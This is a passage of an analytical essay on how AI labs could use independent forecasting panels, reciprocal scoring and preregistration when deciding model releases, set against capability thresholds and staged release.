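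The calculation assumes that experts are right equally often about large and small differences. They are probably right more often about large ones, which would make their advice worth more than calculated. But its value also depends on how often the lab's own staff would be right, since labs don't decide releases by coin toss. Following the experts adds only $5 million if the staff would be right 60% of the time, and loses $5 million if the staff would be right 70% of the time.

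A lab would have trouble finding out which of these is true. Say it wants at most a 5% chance of mistaking lucky guessers for skilled forecasters, and an 80% chance of recognizing forecasters who really are right 65% of the time. The number of scored comparisons it needs is about

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.65 × 0.35)) / 0.15]² ≈ 67

The 1.645 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.842 from the 80% target. Major releases are too infrequent to supply 67 comparisons. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after launching it in ChatGPT. At that rate, collecting 67 comparisons would take more than 13 years, even if the lab somehow learned each time which option had been better. Showing that the forecasters beat a staff known to be right 60% of the time would take about 580 comparisons.

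Better forecasters need far fewer comparisons to show their skill. A panel that was right 86% of the time, like the groups of 30 in the same trials, would need only about 11. A lab that ran two A/B tests a week could collect 67 comparisons in about eight months by asking forecasters to predict each result. The forecasters would then have a record of predicting effects on users, but not on competitors.

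### A six-month delay, with numbers

In the invented example, forecasters estimate that waiting six months cuts the chance of a rival launch from 80% to 65%. Suppose preventing that launch is worth $1 billion to the lab, and the delay would cost $100 million. Waiting is then worthwhile if it cuts the chance by more than 10 percentage points. The estimated 15-point cut would seem to be worth $150 million, which is $50 million more than the delay would cost.

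However, the forecast contains some error, and a large estimate is more likely to be too high than too low if most delays have small effects. Suppose the true effects of such delays follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that forecasters' errors follow one with a standard deviation of *s*. The lab's best estimate is then

forecast × 10² / (10² + *s*²)

The table shows how this shrinks the 15-point forecast. The last column gives the average gain from consulting forecasters before any such decision instead of releasing without asking them.

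| Forecasters' typical error (*s*) | Best estimate | Better choice | Average gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 15.0 points | Wait | $8.3 million |
| 6 points | 11.0 points | Wait | $5.2 million |
| 10 points | 7.5 points | Release | $2.5 million |
| 20 points | 3.0 points | Release | $0.2 million |

The choice changes if the typical error exceeds about 7 points. GPT-6 Astra's typical error in forecasting trials was equivalent to about 6 points, so it would be only just accurate enough. Nobody has measured the error for model releases, which are probably harder to forecast. Even with an error of 6 points, the chance that the true effect exceeds 10 points is only 58%.

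The formula corrects for random error but not for a tendency to exaggerate, which human experts showed in the trials. If forecasters exaggerate effects by just over 10%, the best estimate in the second row falls below 10 points and the lab should release.

Shrinking the estimate often doesn't change the decision. If waiting has no downside, the lab should wait even if the benefit is tiny. If the original forecast was 8 points, the lab should release with or without the correction. And when the stakes are high enough, even a small fraction of the forecast effect justifies the same choice. Suppose forecasters estimate that publishing the weights would add 1 percentage point to the chance of a disaster that does $50 billion of damage, and that withholding them would cost $100 million. The lab would have to cut the estimate by more than 80% before publishing looked better.

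Shrinking estimates can also change which of two options with equal drawbacks looks better, if forecasters know more about one than the other. Suppose a delay has an estimated effect of 12 points with a typical error of 10, and a quieter launch has an estimated effect of 9 points with a typical error of 3. Shrinking lowers the estimate for the delay to 6 points, but the estimate for the quieter launch only to 8.3.

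Sometimes a lab doesn't need a probability to make a release decision. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of research on forecasting methods, describes a climate study that compared policies across 1,611 possible futures. A carbon tax was better than none in every one, so policymakers didn't need to know which future was most likely. A lab could similarly compare its release options under a few very different assumptions about its rivals before commissioning a forecast.

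### A procedure for a major release

A lab that does need forecasts could proceed as follows:

1. Write a causal question for each option, as if the lab committed to it today, and leave everyone free to react. Also write down the smallest effect that would change the decision, such as 10 points. The wording discourages forecasters from treating the decision as evidence about rivals. The stated minimum stops managers from moving it after they see the forecasts.
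2. Recruit two panels of people with good records and no stake in the launch, keep them apart, and use reciprocal scoring. They then have a reason to work hard on the option the lab will reject. The lab shouldn't show them its own estimate, because fp21 reports that the benefits of teamwork disappear when a group starts from an overly optimistic figure.
3. Show both panels the confidential evidence that the decision-makers have. This removes much of the confounding that comes from private information.
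4. Before deciding, deposit every forecast with an outside party, along with the choice that managers would make without the forecasts. Nobody can then rewrite the forecasts later, and the lab can see whether they changed anything.
5. Score the forecasts for the option the lab takes, using indicators with fixed dates. This exposes careless forecasters and shared errors about the pace of events.
6. Publish the questions, forecasts and scores once the last question closes, including the forecasts for rejected options. The lab can remove dangerous details. Outsiders could then judge the size of the estimated effects, which they can't do for GPT-4.

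The procedure doesn't require the lab to choose at random, so it never has to risk taking an unsafe option.

The third step has a partial precedent. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether attackers could make gpt-oss dangerous (METR, 2025). It signed a nondisclosure agreement and saw an unpublished draft and transcripts of earlier tests. OpenAI limited the recommendations to changes it could make within 14 business days, and adopted 9 of the 17. METR did not evaluate whether OpenAI should publish the weights, the question a forecasting panel would help answer.

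Sharing confidential evidence with forecasters may not improve their accuracy much. fp21 reports that people with classified information forecast no better than outsiders. But the main reason to share it is to reduce confounding.

These steps won't expose a mistaken belief about rivals that both panels share, because the lab never observes the rejected option.

### Selective use, money and leaks

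Managers who want to launch could commission several panels and cite the one they like. If five panels each have an independent error of about 6 points, the lowest estimate will average 7 points below the truth. A true effect of 15 points would then look like 8, and the lab would release. The outside party can prevent this if the lab must register every panel before that panel starts work.

Labs have legitimate secrets, but keeping the record inside the lab isn't enough, because readers can't tell whether a lab applied a rule they have never seen. When METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for calling a model highly capable, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but didn't reveal them. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's account before publication, and asked METR to remove a reference to a confidential draft. METR removed it and says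 that its conclusions didn't change.

Managers may also ignore a forecast. fp21 describes an experiment in which forecasters received good advice from an algorithm. Those with national security experience were more likely to disregard it and were less accurate than the others. Managers will sometimes be right to overrule the forecasters, because they may know something the panels don't. A lab can therefore allow this but require managers to record a reason first.

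Forecasters may also have a financial reason to favor launching, because the lab that pays them profits from launches and they may hope to be hired again. Having someone other than the lab choose them would help. In April 2026, Anthropic moved in this direction by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request external reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. The trust could do the same for forecasting panels, though it would be more independent if it chose the forecasters itself instead of approving names the company proposed.

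Every additional forecaster could also leak the lab's plans. If each of 24 people has a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 21%. A lab could reduce this risk by running AI forecasters on its own servers, but it would then rely on an AI model, possibly one of its own, for advice about its own launch.

### Does forecasting change decisions?

In 2026, a former top-ranked Manifold user argued in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* that the effective altruism movement had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting without getting "demonstrably better decisions." The user also argued that forecasting feels productive mainly because it is fun, and that its supporters start with a tool and then look for problems to use it on.

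The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that its work had informed US national security officials and AI companies' policies on scaling up their models, but that most details were confidential. The head of the Swift Centre, which sells forecasting services, also said it had worked with frontier labs. In one of the few public examples, a grantmaker invited proposals for better AI benchmarks, partly because forecasters had predicted that AI would soon max out most existing ones.

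A critic in the discussion of the post objected that informing a decision isn't the same as improving it. The institute's chief executive agreed and said the institute had mostly shown its evidence to its funders. Both replies came from people who earn their living from forecasting. The original author risked a reputation in forecasting by attacking it, which makes the criticism more credible but doesn't show that it is correct.

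Neither side has a comparison group. The claim that a forecast improved a lab's decision is also counterfactual, so nobody can check it without knowing what the lab would have decided without the forecast. The fourth step of the procedure would supply that information. Vivalt, who studied AI forecasts of trials, said she was planning a randomized trial of how forecasts affect decisions in her field. She was also "extremely confident" that organizations spending over $100 billion a year were interested in forecasts, but she expected most of them to do nothing substantive with the forecasts.

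A lab could run its own trial on smaller choices. It could take 100 decisions about features or safeguard settings, give managers forecasts for a random half, and then use A/B tests to check whether they picked the better option more often when they had forecasts. The lab would learn whether its managers use forecasts well, at least when the stakes are low.

Some of the disagreement is about what forecasting is for. A grantmaker at the charity Founders Pledge doubted that any important institution would act differently if a forecast were 65% instead of 63%, and thought further gains in precision were probably not worth paying for. In the delay example, an error of 2 points would rarely matter, but an error of 10 would. The people the grantmaker interviewed mostly valued the process of forecasting, because it makes a group ask precise questions and find out where its members disagree. The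 organizer of a yearly survey of AI forecasts wrote that the survey was meant to show how fast AI is moving relative to expectations and whose predictions are most accurate, not to produce predictions directly useful for important decisions. A lab could use such a survey to recruit a panel of forecasters, but it would still have to ask them its own questions.

### Thresholds, experts and staged release

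A lab using a fixed capability threshold tests what a model can do and acts when the result crosses a line set in advance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids deploying a model with "High" capabilities until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risks. For "Critical" capabilities, it also requires such safeguards during development. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

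On the evening of August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule this out for Astra. The next day, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced tighter security and a pause in internal work with the model that didn't yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI didn't need to estimate how rivals would respond, and it acted in far less time than it would take to recruit two panels.

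But the threshold did not define what would make a release safe enough. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI released Astra with stronger protections after confirming that the model met the Critical threshold. To decide that the protections were sufficient, OpenAI had to judge what attackers would manage to do despite them. Forecasters could have put probabilities on that. In the weeks before the release, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had acknowledged that the company needed a broader approach than its existing framework.

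Competition can also weaken a threshold, as the marginal-risk clauses described earlier show. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pause even if its rivals didn't. Once a threshold depends on what rivals do, the lab again needs to forecast their behavior.

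Expert judgment works better for problems that nobody has thought to measure. The GPT-4o testers sensed something that the A/B test did not show, and OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns that held back GPT-6.1 Astra. But these cases became public, and there may be many others in which experts had vague doubts about a model that turned out to be fine. A lab could ask each tester to estimate the probability that it will have to withdraw an update within two weeks. After enough updates, the lab would learn whose doubts to take most seriously.

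For most hosted models, a staged release is a better guide than a forecast of the same outcome, because the lab sees how real people use the model and can still withdraw it. Forecasts can add the most where the early stages reveal little. A lab can't learn from vetted partners what criminals would do with general access, or from a trial on its own servers what people would do with published weights. Rivals may also respond to the first announcement, however few people have access, so a lab that is worried about a race should ask its forecasters how rivals would respond before the first stage begins.
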